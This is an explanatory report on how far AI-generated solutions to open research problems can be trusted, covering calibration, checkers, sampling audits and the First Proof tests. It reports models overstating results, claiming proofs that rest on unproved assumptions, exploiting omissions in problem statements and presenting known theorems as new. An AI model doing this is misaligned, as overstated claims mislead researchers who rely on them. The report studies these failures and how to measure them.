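# Can AI solutions to open research problems be trusted, and how can that be tested before release?

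## What it means to trust an AI system's answer to an open problem

An open problem is a research question that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has answered. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed so many that a public website tracks his alone. Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), counted 1,105 problems on the site at the end of October 2025, of which 685 were open.

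Large language models are programs that learn to continue text by training on huge amounts of it. AI systems built on them now produce answers to open research problems, and the companies that develop these systems publish the answers. Some answers come from an internal model, which the developer uses but has not released, so outsiders cannot rerun it. Readers of the announcement have to judge the answer by the written argument and whatever checks the company made.

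### Why an open problem is harder to grade than an exam

The people who set problems for a mathematics competition already know the answers. Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that competition mathematics also has a fixed syllabus, a guarantee that every problem has a solution, and a large archive of past problems to train on. Research has no such guarantee, because a conjecture may be false, or the standard axioms of mathematics may not decide it either way. A proof can run to hundreds of pages with no answer key to check it against, and one wrong lemma (an intermediate result) invalidates everything that depends on it.

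*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) argues that wrong AI solutions tend not to look wrong, because generative AI optimizes for output that appears satisfactory, which is not the same as output that is satisfactory. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI models 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics and examined how the write-ups overstated their results. Typically, a model presented a result as proved when it depended on an unproved assumption, extended a finite check to an infinite family without justification, or left an exceptional case out of a classification. A proof can have any of these faults and still seem reasonable to someone reading it sentence by sentence.

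Experts miss such faults too. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians posted First Proof, a set of ten problems they had solved in their own research without ever putting the solutions online. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran an internal model on all ten. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company at first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Harvard FAS reported that the organizers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to vet, even though they had their own solutions for comparison, which no one has for an open problem.

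### Ways of checking a proof

Most mathematicians write informal proofs, meaning proofs in ordinary mathematical prose for a reader to check. An informal proof can be careful even if its author writes "the other case is similar" and trusts the reader to see why.

A formal proof is written in a language that software can check step by step, so the author has to supply the other case or name a procedure that generates it. For AI results that language is usually Lean, a programming language and proof checker in which a small trusted program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof. Translating a statement and its proof into such a language is called formalization. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but this doesn't establish statement fidelity, which means that the formal statement matches the problem people wanted solved.

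An AI checker is an AI system that looks for errors in a proof or paper. It can read ordinary prose, so nobody has to formalize the argument first, but its verdict is a judgment, and it may pass an invalid proof or reject a valid one. Liu treats these as separate error rates because a checker that passes everything would never reject a valid proof but would miss every error.

### Five claims inside "solved"

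People who say that an AI system solved an open problem may be claiming any of five things, and they often do not say which.

Trusting an AI system's answer to an open problem means, most basically, trusting that its argument is correct. For example, a model might return a twelve-page proof of a conjecture that four colors suffice to color every network in a certain family so that no two linked points match. The proof uses induction. It removes one point, colors the smaller network, and puts the point back. On page nine, the smaller network turns out not to belong to the family, so the proof can't assume that four colors are enough for it. The conjecture may still be true, but the proof gives no reason to think so.

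A correct argument can also answer a different question from the one intended. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether, for every *n*, there are two sets of *n* whole numbers with the same sum, the same sum of squares and the same sum of cubes, but forgets to write that the two sets must differ. The model answers yes and gives the same set twice. Something similar happened with Erdős problem 728, which concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a*+*b*−*n*)!. The written problem required *a*+*b* to exceed *n* by more than a multiple of log *n* but, as *Formal Conjectures* (2026) notes, omitted the upper limit that makes it difficult. Without that limit, one can take *a* = *b* = *n* for large *n*, and both expressions become *n*!*n*!. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that one earlier solution resolved a version of the problem, but nobody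 was sure it was the intended one. An AI system later settled the problem.

Trusting an answer also means trusting that it is new, since a correct proof may repeat a published result. A model might correctly prove that some method of packing boxes never wastes more than a fifth of the space, when a 1974 conference paper had already proved the same theorem using the word "intervals" for boxes. Sawhney and Sellke report that work with OpenAI's GPT-5 turned up published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the website had not marked as known. According to Liu, another Erdős problem, number 397, had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a study of AI-guided proofs in one branch of analysis, found that an AI agent sometimes comes across a theorem in the literature and at first writes as if it had proved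 something new. A literature search can find an earlier proof but can never fully confirm that none exists, as *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* acknowledges about its own result.

A paper that presents a new theorem also makes a claim about who deserves credit, and that claim can be wrong. Say a doctoral student explains the key step of an unfinished proof at a seminar, and the notes go online. A year later a model produces a complete proof that uses the same step, and the manuscript cites nobody. Liu reports that some specialists thought the model behind the results OpenAI released in August 2026 might have drawn key ideas from work they had not yet published. Credit also determines who is responsible for mistakes. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) discusses a paper that lists only "OpenAI" as its author, and notes that most publishers bar AI tools from authorship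 because a tool cannot take responsibility. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) restates the older norm that a paper's authors understand the argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it.

That norm includes the last claim, that somebody understands the solution. Lean might accept a 40,000-line proof that a method for simulating airflow over a wing never becomes unstable. If an engineer then asks whether this still holds when the wing bends, nobody at the company can tell, because nobody knows which steps relied on a rigid wing. Real proofs can be much longer. Liu describes the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean formalization, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note.

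How much this matters is in dispute. Tao would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete even after formal verification, and thinks authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. In *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, Lehalle (2026) gives a reason: readers learn from a paper why its authors chose the problem and the angle, which steps are weak enough to be worth improving, and which are strong enough to reuse, and they can learn none of that from a Lean script. Tao's rule seems too strict for someone who needs only the truth of one theorem, but more reasonable once that person needs a slightly different theorem, as the engineer did.

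Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence on AI mathematics into six kinds, including fidelity to the intended problem, the scope of verification, the human contribution, and originality. They warn that strength in one does not automatically make up for a gap in another. The evidence a reader needs depends on how they will use the result. Someone building on a theorem needs a correct argument for the intended statement, while a prize committee would also have to check novelty and credit.

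### Solve rate, precision and calibration

A developer who tries a model on many problems can score it in two ways. The solve rate is the share of attempted problems that the model solves correctly. Precision is the share of announced solutions that are correct. A solution is correct if its argument holds and answers the intended question. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Problems attempted | Solutions announced | Announced solutions that are correct | Solve rate | Precision |
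|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9% | 90% |
| Model B | 100 | 95 | 57 | 57% | 60% |

Model B is the better problem solver by a wide margin and the worse source of announcements. (If the developer announces every correct solution, precision cannot fall below the solve rate, because nobody can announce more solutions than there were attempts. A model that solves most of its problems therefore has fairly good precision even if it announces everything.)

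Precision matters most when deciding what to publish. When model A fails to solve a problem, the problem stays open and nobody outside the company is worse off. Model B's 38 false solutions are published alongside 57 true ones, and readers can't tell which are which without checking all 95. A less careful reader may cite a false theorem or stop working on a problem that is still open. However, a developer can raise precision by announcing only the safest results. The solve rate guards against that, but calculating it requires a count of the failures, and Adamczewski (2026) observes in *OEIS Open* that recent reports of AI solving open problems do not disclose how many problems the AI attempted.

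Adamczewski's own test shows how a system can have a low solve rate but high precision. The test gave language models 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers and counted an answer only if it came with a formal proof that passed an automatic check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, a solve rate of 30%. Because the check rejected failed proofs, a wrong answer could count as a success mainly if the conjecture had been mistranslated into formal language. Adamczewski thinks the set probably contains some mistranslations.

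Without such a filter, the score depends on which outputs count as wrong. *ProofCouncil* (2026) tested an AI agent for mathematics on open problems collected from mathematicians at ETH Zurich and received 21 reviews of its output. The reviewers judged five outputs to be complete solutions and two more to be promising but not yet fully verified. Two others had misread the problem and correctly solved an easier one. No reviewer reported that an output claiming to solve the stated problem was false. If only false solutions count as wrong, precision appears perfect, at a solve rate of about 24%. If all nine outputs had been released as solutions to the stated problems and the misreadings counted as wrong, precision would have been between 56% and 78%, depending on whether the two unverified outputs are correct.

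Nobody can compute precision on the day of an announcement, because it depends on which solutions later prove right. However, a developer may already have the model's stated confidence. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that prove right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns some answers a 25% chance of being correct. A quarter of those answers should be correct, and if only 10% are, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

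Early evidence on open problems is discouraging. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 choose open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the model was highly overconfident, although more often than not it gave higher chances to the problems it went on to resolve than to those it didn't.

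Good calibration would not be enough to make a model's answers trustworthy either. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test on theoretical computer science, one setting of Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of 1.7%, but an automatic verifier accepted only 2.0% of its proofs. A model can achieve a calibration error that low by giving every proof a very low probability of being correct. Those probabilities would be accurate on average but wouldn't help anyone find the few correct proofs.

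### From single results to hundreds at a time

At the start of 2026, AI solutions to open problems came one or a few at a time, mostly to minor questions from the Erdős list, and interested mathematicians could look at each one. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in the plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) followed in August. In October, the company released 722 manuscripts together, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. This was a bulk release, in which many results are published at once, before anyone has fully verified or understood each of them. In a staged release, results are published in steps, and each step begins only after the results have passed a set check. In August, Tao had described the change as a move from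 proof scarcity to proof abundance, and he expected AI-generated proofs to accumulate faster than anyone could verify them. The Erdős website already held dozens of these proofs, many of them probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to vouch.

How much confidence does an AI system's answer to an open problem deserve, given what people know about the system and the checks on its output? What should a developer check before asking others to rely on the answer?

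## How a developer can put a number on its confidence

A developer can estimate what share of a batch of unpublished proofs is correct without checking every proof. It can use the model's stated confidence, a checker whose error rates it has measured, or a random sample that experts read in full. All three methods require people to eventually determine whether some results are correct.

### Scoring stated confidence

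Suppose a model gives each of *N* claims a probability *p* of being right. Let *y* equal 1 for a claim that turns out right and 0 for one that doesn't. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of *p*, a share *p* of the claims with that probability are right. Few data sets contain enough claims at exactly 62% to test this, so statisticians sort the claims into bands (50–59%, 60–69% and so on). In each band they compare the mean forecast with the share of claims that proved right. The average gap, weighted by the number *n* of claims in each band, is the binned calibration error:

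calibration error = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |mean *p* − mean *y*|, summed over the bands

The Brier score does without bands and averages the squared error of the individual forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)², summed over the claims

Zero is the best possible value of both. A forecaster who answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens.

In the experiment on open geometry problems by Khaitan and colleagues, the model's 87 forecasts of its own success came out as follows.

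| Stated chance | Problems | Mean forecast | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The lowest band contributes 42/87 × (0.525 − 0.048), or 0.23, to the calibration error of 0.51. The model's forecasts implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, so it would have done better by answering 50% every time.

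The model resolved 10.3% of the problems. Forecasting 10.3% for every problem would have brought the calibration error to zero and the Brier score to 0.093 without ranking the problems at all. Khaitan and colleagues therefore measured ranking separately, as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. This was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. The model resolved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A team with a limited budget would have done well to start with the problems that had the highest forecasts. The evidence is thin, though, because one argument resolved two linked problems and another resolved three, which leaves closer to six independent successes than nine.

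Both measures require *y*. When the forecast is "I will solve this problem", *y* is known once the attempt ends, provided that somebody can tell a solution from a failure. To do that, Khaitan and colleagues used Lean proofs and compared the formal statements with the informal ones. A forecast such as "a 40% chance of success" also needs to state a budget, because Adamczewski found that solve rates on the integer-sequence conjectures rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

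A developer deciding what to publish is making a different forecast, that a finished proof is right, and may wait years to find out whether it is. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to GPT-5.6 Sol, then passed the unresolved ones to two stronger OpenAI models in turn. The models could return a proof, a counterexample or the verdict "unresolved". They proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. No expert has checked these, so nobody can yet calculate a Brier score or a calibration error for them.

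### What one checker adds

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 open problems and gets 100 right. The developer runs all 1,000 proofs through a checker that passes 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. The checker passes 90 correct proofs and 45 wrong ones, so only 67% of the 135 proofs that pass are correct. The share is this low even though the checker rejects 95% of wrong proofs, because the model produced nine wrong proofs for every correct one.

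The calculation is quicker in odds. Before the check, the odds that a proof is correct are 1 to 9. A correct proof is 18 times as likely to pass as a wrong one (90% divided by 5%), so a pass multiplies the odds by 18 and makes them 2 to 1. The result depends heavily on the starting odds. If the model had got 500 of the 1,000 right, 95% of the passing proofs would be correct, compared with 15% if it had got ten right.

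In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent, Aletheia, on 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. The odds of solving any one of them were low. Aletheia's built-in verifier passed 212 of its responses as potentially correct, and people could grade 200 of those. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the problem as intended. Precision was therefore 32% if correct answers to misread questions count, and 6.5% if they don't.

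A multiplier of 18 may also be optimistic. *Theoria* (2026) tested a verifier that certifies an answer only if it can express the reasoning as a valid step-by-step trace. The solver had answered 155 of 185 problems correctly. Among the 105 answers that the verifier certified, 97 were correct, and among the 80 it declined, 58 were. It thus certified 63% of the correct answers and between a quarter and a third of the wrong ones, which makes the multiplier a little over 2. In the example above, a checker that weak would raise the share of correct proofs from 10% to about 20%. (Theoria's task was hard in one respect: the solver had web search, so the errors that remained were ones a search had failed to correct.)

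A developer who knows only how many proofs passed review cannot work out how many are correct. In the study of 200 random conjectures, a new instance of the same model reviewed each proposed resolution, and 84% passed. If the reviewer passes 90% of correct resolutions and 5% of wrong ones, that pass rate implies that more than 99% of the passing resolutions are correct. If it passes the same share of correct resolutions but 70% of wrong ones, the figure falls to 75%. The 84% is therefore not a measure of correctness, and Jenne and colleagues do not present it as one.

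### Two checkers that make the same mistakes

The obvious remedy for a checker that accepts some wrong proofs is to add a second checker. If the second is as good as the first and makes its errors independently, it passes 81 of the 90 correct proofs that the first accepted and about two (5%) of the 45 wrong ones. Precision rises from 67% to 97%.

Now suppose both checkers pass the same wrong proofs. The second again passes 81 correct proofs, but it also passes all 45 wrong ones, so precision is 64%. That is lower than with one checker, because the second rejects nine correct proofs and no wrong ones. Real pairs of checkers probably fall between these two cases.

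| Share of the 45 wrong proofs that the second checker also passes | Correct proofs left | Wrong proofs left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 81 | 2 | 97% |
| 20% | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| 50% | 81 | 22 or 23 | 78% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 81 | 45 | 64% |

A developer who multiplies 5% by 5% and reports that only one wrong proof in 400 gets through has assumed that the two checkers err independently, as in the first row. Studies of AI errors suggest that this assumption is unsafe. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate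 models, even when they came from different companies. A developer therefore can't count on getting independent checks by choosing the two most accurate models.

When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people.

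These studies compared answers and forecasts. None measured how often two checkers pass the same wrong proof, so a developer can't use them to work out which row of the table applies. The developer can find out by running both checkers on proofs with known errors and counting the errors that both miss. The errors should come from the developer's own model, since errors planted by hand may be easier to spot.

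Some causes of shared error are easy to remove. The *ProofCouncil* agent used GPT-5.5 Pro both to write proofs and to criticize them. On one First Proof problem, a critic that had followed the earlier drafts accepted an incomplete proof at seven points, and a fresh instance of the same model rejected it each time. But a fresh critic still receives the author's version of the problem, and *ProofCouncil* notes that a critic that shares the author's reading is unlikely to notice a misreading.

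In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) conclude from cases like this that agreement between tools counts as evidence only when the tools rest on different grounds, such as formal proof and exact computation. Even then, they do not count it as evidence that the tools checked the intended claim. They also concede that different kinds of tools may fail together, since programs that separate teams wrote independently have done so.

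### Auditing a random sample

An audit avoids most of these assumptions. The developer draws papers at random and has experts read each one until they are satisfied that it is right or wrong. If a share *e* of a large batch is wrong, the chance that 60 random papers are all correct is (1 − *e*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *e* is 4.9%. An audit that finds no errors in 60 papers therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, any error rate above about 5%. In a batch of 700 papers, that still allows about 34 wrong ones, or 32 if the calculation accounts for the sample being a noticeable part of the batch. When an audit finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of papers checked gives a rough upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence.

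One wrong paper among the 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%, or about 54 papers in 700. To get the limit down to 1% in a large batch, the experts would have to read about 300 papers and find no errors. These figures assume the experts catch every error in the papers they read. If they catch 80% of the errors, the limit after a clean audit of 60 papers is 6.1%, or 43 papers in 700.

The developer also has to decide beforehand what counts as an error. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven mathematicians read one of the agent's proofs. None reported an error in the argument, but two judged the proof incomplete because it left out too much detail. If the developer decided whether such a proof counts as an error only after seeing the verdicts, it could choose the error rate it preferred.

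Errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across the batch. Long proofs have more steps that could be wrong, the model may be weaker in some fields, and a paper whose main theorem Lean has checked carries different risks from one that no software has checked. An auditor can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the batch into groups by field, length and verification status, and sampling each group separately. The following example uses invented numbers for a batch of 700.

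| Group | Papers | Audited | Wrong | Estimated wrong in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a Lean proof | 300 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, no Lean proof | 250 | 20 | 1 | 12 or 13 |
| Long, no Lean proof | 150 | 20 | 4 | 30 |

The estimate for the whole batch is 42 or 43 wrong papers, about 6%. Dividing the five errors by the 60 audited papers would give 8%, which is too high because the auditors read a larger share of the long papers than of the others. The developer also learns where to focus its next month of checking, but small subgroups provide little information. If ten papers from one field contain no errors, the developer can rule out only error rates above 26% in that field.

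The formula also assumes that papers fail independently, but if several papers rely on the same false lemma, all their proofs fail. Suppose the 60 audited papers consist of 20 families of three, and each family stands or falls together. The auditors then have only 20 independent observations, and a clean audit is consistent with an error rate as high as 14%, or 97 papers in 700. Eigner and colleagues report that the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release form 372 families, and a single shared error accounted for three withdrawals. An auditor can avoid this problem by sampling families first and then one paper from each, and can have someone check the most widely used lemmas separately.

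Even a very good audit doesn't show which of the unread papers are wrong. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct, and argues that mathematicians could not rely on it because they couldn't pick out the bad one. The essay grants that human papers can be wrong more often than that, but readers have learned which signs of care to look for in them. It also calls any nonzero error rate unusable. That seems too strong for someone who wants a promising idea and will check it anyway, but the worry is sound for anyone building on many results at once. If a theorem depends on 30 such papers and their errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are correct is only 74%.

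### Confidence in finished work

A developer could also ask the model how sure it is of each proof, but the wording of the question affects the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as a user's, whether or not it was right. Some wrong answers received close to 0% confidence as a user's answer and up to 60% as the model's. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, but it gives a developer reason to ask about a proof in a new session, without mentioning who wrote it.

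*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, goes further and treats a model's confidence as uninformative about correctness. The geometry experiment suggests that this is too strong, since the model's forecasts ranked the problems better than chance. But the model made those forecasts before attempting the problems, and a model may be a worse judge of a proof it has just spent hours on.

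Declining to answer is the crudest way to express low confidence, and models seldom did it in 2025. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) found that models reported being unable to solve the problem in 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect proofs it examined. OpenAI's o3 produced all but five of those 114, and even o3 was more likely to give a wrong proof than to report failure. *IMProofBench* (2025) found that models almost always attempted a definite answer even to open problems, although users strongly preferred no answer to a convincing mistake.

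*Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026) took 87 statements from the abstracts of recent papers, altered each one to make it false, and asked models to prove it. A model passed if it recognized that the statement was false or admitted that it could not prove it. GPT-5.5 passed on 72% of the statements, its predecessor GPT-5.4 on 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 on less than 5%. The improvement between the two OpenAI models suggests that developers can improve this behavior quickly. An open conjecture may also be false, so anyone who asks a model to prove one may be unknowingly asking it to prove a false statement. Asking the model to prove or disprove the conjecture at least leaves both answers open.

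Some systems now abstain by design. Two versions of Aletheia attempted the ten First Proof problems, and both returned nothing on the same four. Google DeepMind (2026) says that the agent's ability to report failure made researchers more efficient, but the remaining answers still needed checking. Of the six solutions each version offered, the majority view of the experts was that one version had four right and the other had five, including the disputed proof with the missing detail. Feng and colleagues report six problems solved out of ten, but they counted the better of the two solutions to each problem, which experts had picked. A developer that released either version's six solutions without review would have published at least one bad solution.

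GPT-5.5 Pro did better on a single problem, the sum-product conjecture, which concerns how few distinct sums and products a set of numbers can have. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports eight independent trials, seven of which produced correct disproofs. The eighth produced an incomplete argument, which the model did not present as finished.

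### Agreement between repeated attempts

Since a model's answers vary from one run to the next, a developer can run it many times on the same problem and check how often the answers agree. This method, called self-consistency, is based on the idea that correct reasoning leads to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether a model's agreement with itself indicates that its answer is correct. It used 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, collected by 53 participants in a graduate course who asked each question 50 times. The questions came from a graduate-level science test with four options and from a mathematics competition. Majority answers were correct more often when agreement was higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model and the test. The largest model agreed with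 itself the most, and its agreement was the most misleading. On the science test, at least 80% of its answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The participants had not recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and again found that the largest model agreed with itself more without being more accurate.

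GPT-4.1 does not write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as newer models do. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of that reasoning with Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning users can switch on and off. Althoubi tested two sizes of the model on five tests, collected eight answers to each question, and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. They matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the rate rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. Reasoning also made the model wrong less often, so voting did not become less useful overall, but a unanimous wrong answer became harder to tell from a unanimous right one.

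Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The majority answer from 51 attempts then has only about a 7% chance of being right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most problems in a difficult science test, and that the level of agreement did not reveal which problems were affected.

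Agreement between attempts can be more misleading for open conjectures than in these tests. Proofs differ in wording, so a developer can compare only their conclusions, which for many conjectures are just "true" or "false". With only two options, all wrong conclusions are the same. If a conjecture is false because of one obscure exception, 50 attempts that overlook the exception will all agree that the conjecture is true.

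### From solved problems to open ones

A developer usually measures calibration and checker error rates on problems with known answers, then applies them to problems without known answers, but such figures can change a great deal between tasks. Aletheia scored 95.1% on Olympiad-level proofs, according to *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), while 6.5% of the graded candidates from the earlier version that worked on the Erdős problems were correct as intended. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. A version of the same model overestimated its chances on the geometry conjectures by an average of 51 percentage points. Judging a picture also differs from predicting the outcome of a research project in ways other than whether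 the answer is known, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of openness, but it is a good reason not to apply a calibration figure from one task to another.

One difference is that a solution to an open problem starts with lower odds of being correct. Solved problems were all within somebody's reach, and the model may have read their solutions in training. Even if a checker's error rates stay the same on open problems, the solutions it passes could be wrong much more often, as in the example where precision fell from 67% to 15%.

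The checker's error rates may change too. A 5% false-pass rate applies to wrong proofs that are checked once, but many AI systems revise a proof until the checker accepts it. If each revision of a wrong proof had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 revisions passed would be 64%. The true figure is probably lower because successive drafts resemble one another, but the loop still selects for errors that the checker misses. A developer can account for this by measuring error rates on the output of the whole loop, or by reserving one checker for use after the loop ends.

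Confidence signals that a developer fits to solved problems can also fail. Althoubi tuned ways of weighting answers by confidence on one set of mathematics problems and tried them on four other tests. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test, including those on the original set, reliably beat a plain majority vote. One signal, the probability the model assigned to its answer word by word, indicated correct answers when reasoning was off but wrong ones when it was on.

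Finally, the wording of open problems is less settled than that of textbook theorems. Of the 92 geometry problems that were still open when the model made its forecasts, Khaitan and colleagues had to drop five. Three did not state a clear true-or-false question. The other two left out a condition, and the model had "solved" them by exploiting the omission. A test built from textbook theorems would contain few such problems, so a model's score on it would be little evidence of how it handles them.

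A developer can avoid part of this problem by calibrating on open problems whose proofs Lean can check. In Adamczewski's test, a model could prove either a conjecture or its negation, so false conjectures could be settled too, and each accepted proof gave an outcome without the need to wait for a referee. But most of the conjectures had probably received little attention, and nearly all concern whole numbers and elementary operations. A forecast or checker that performs well on them could still do badly on a fifty-page geometry paper, because Lean's library lacks many of the definitions needed to state theorems in that field.

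## Controlled tests on problems whose answers can be checked

An announcement of solved problems usually leaves out the attempts that failed. A controlled test fixes the list of problems before the model sees them, so failures count too. Someone still has to judge the answers, and First Proof makes that easier by using problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not published. OEIS Open and a few similar tests use unsolved problems and accept only answers that a program can check. The builders of Aletheia and QED tested these two AI systems on open problems and had experts read the results.

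### First Proof's trial round

The ten problems of February 2026 ranged from symplectic geometry to numerical linear algebra. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most were lemmas from larger papers whose main results the organizers considered out of reach for current systems. The organizers posted the problems with encrypted answers, which they made readable about a week later.

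No model could have read the answers, but the questions were less well protected. The organizers had tried about 20 candidate problems on public models from Google and OpenAI. They opted out of training on the chats, but Google still stored them for three days and OpenAI for 30. The organizers chose only questions for which the models found no existing answer, so the final ten are not a random sample of the lemmas that mathematicians need. They did not call the set a benchmark, because it was small and had no grading scheme.

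Public models did poorly in the organizers' own tests. Kolda reports in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that one Google and one OpenAI model solved two of the ten problems. Both models solved problem 10, which Kolda had contributed, using a published technique that neither cited. Kolda suspected a common source only because the two answers were so alike.

OpenAI did better with an internal model that was still in training. It published all ten attempts and at some point rated six of them as likely correct (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). It later dropped problem 2 from that list, as described earlier, leaving five. Staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts, so the five results reflect the work of both the model and the staff. The organizers did not enforce any rules about human help,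 and Harvard FAS reports that it could be hard to tell how much of a solution was the AI's own work.

Feng and colleagues report six successes for Google DeepMind's Aletheia (problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10), counting the better of its two versions' answers on each problem. On problem 7, for instance, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) treats one version's proof as invalid and the other's as valid. The total also depends on the voting rule. Feng and colleagues used the majority verdict of the experts, who disagreed only about problem 8. *RMA* (2026), which also had experts grade First Proof answers, requires every assigned expert to accept a solution. Under that rule, the same votes would give Aletheia five successes.

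The two companies' systems solved partly different problems. OpenAI's model apparently solved problems 4 and 6, for which Aletheia returned no solution, while Aletheia solved problem 2, for which OpenAI's model had produced a convincing but wrong proof.

OpenAI was therefore wrong about at least one of the six attempts it had believed in, and each version of Aletheia was wrong about one or two of the six answers it offered. Outside readers found between two-thirds and five-sixths of the answers each entrant had thought right to be correct. These shares are rough because each rests on only six answers, but they suggest that even a selective developer should expect some of its chosen proofs to fail.

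### The rounds that First Proof ran itself

For the second round, in June 2026, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves instead of relying on entrants' accounts of what they had done. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four systems on rented servers, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. Three were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times, splits up the work and checks it. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt for each problem.

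Contributors could share their problems with AI systems only if the provider stored none of the data. Under that condition, they tried the problems on several strong models for up to 30 minutes, and the models solved none of the final ten. However, a mathematician had already solved each of the ten in at most eight pages, and an open problem may have no solution that short.

Thirty expert referees graded 39 solutions. The answer to problem 6 from ProofCouncil, one of the harnesses, was missing because of a technical fault. Two or three referees read each solution, which was labelled with a random animal name so that they would not know which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to repair it without anyone checking the repair. A correct proof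 could not fail because of bad writing or missing citations.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Referees thought solutions to two more might be repairable with substantial work, and no system made real progress on the problem in metric geometry. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with "six or seven" problems. First Proof's later figures imply seven for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil's run cost about $3,200 and ChatGPT's $117.

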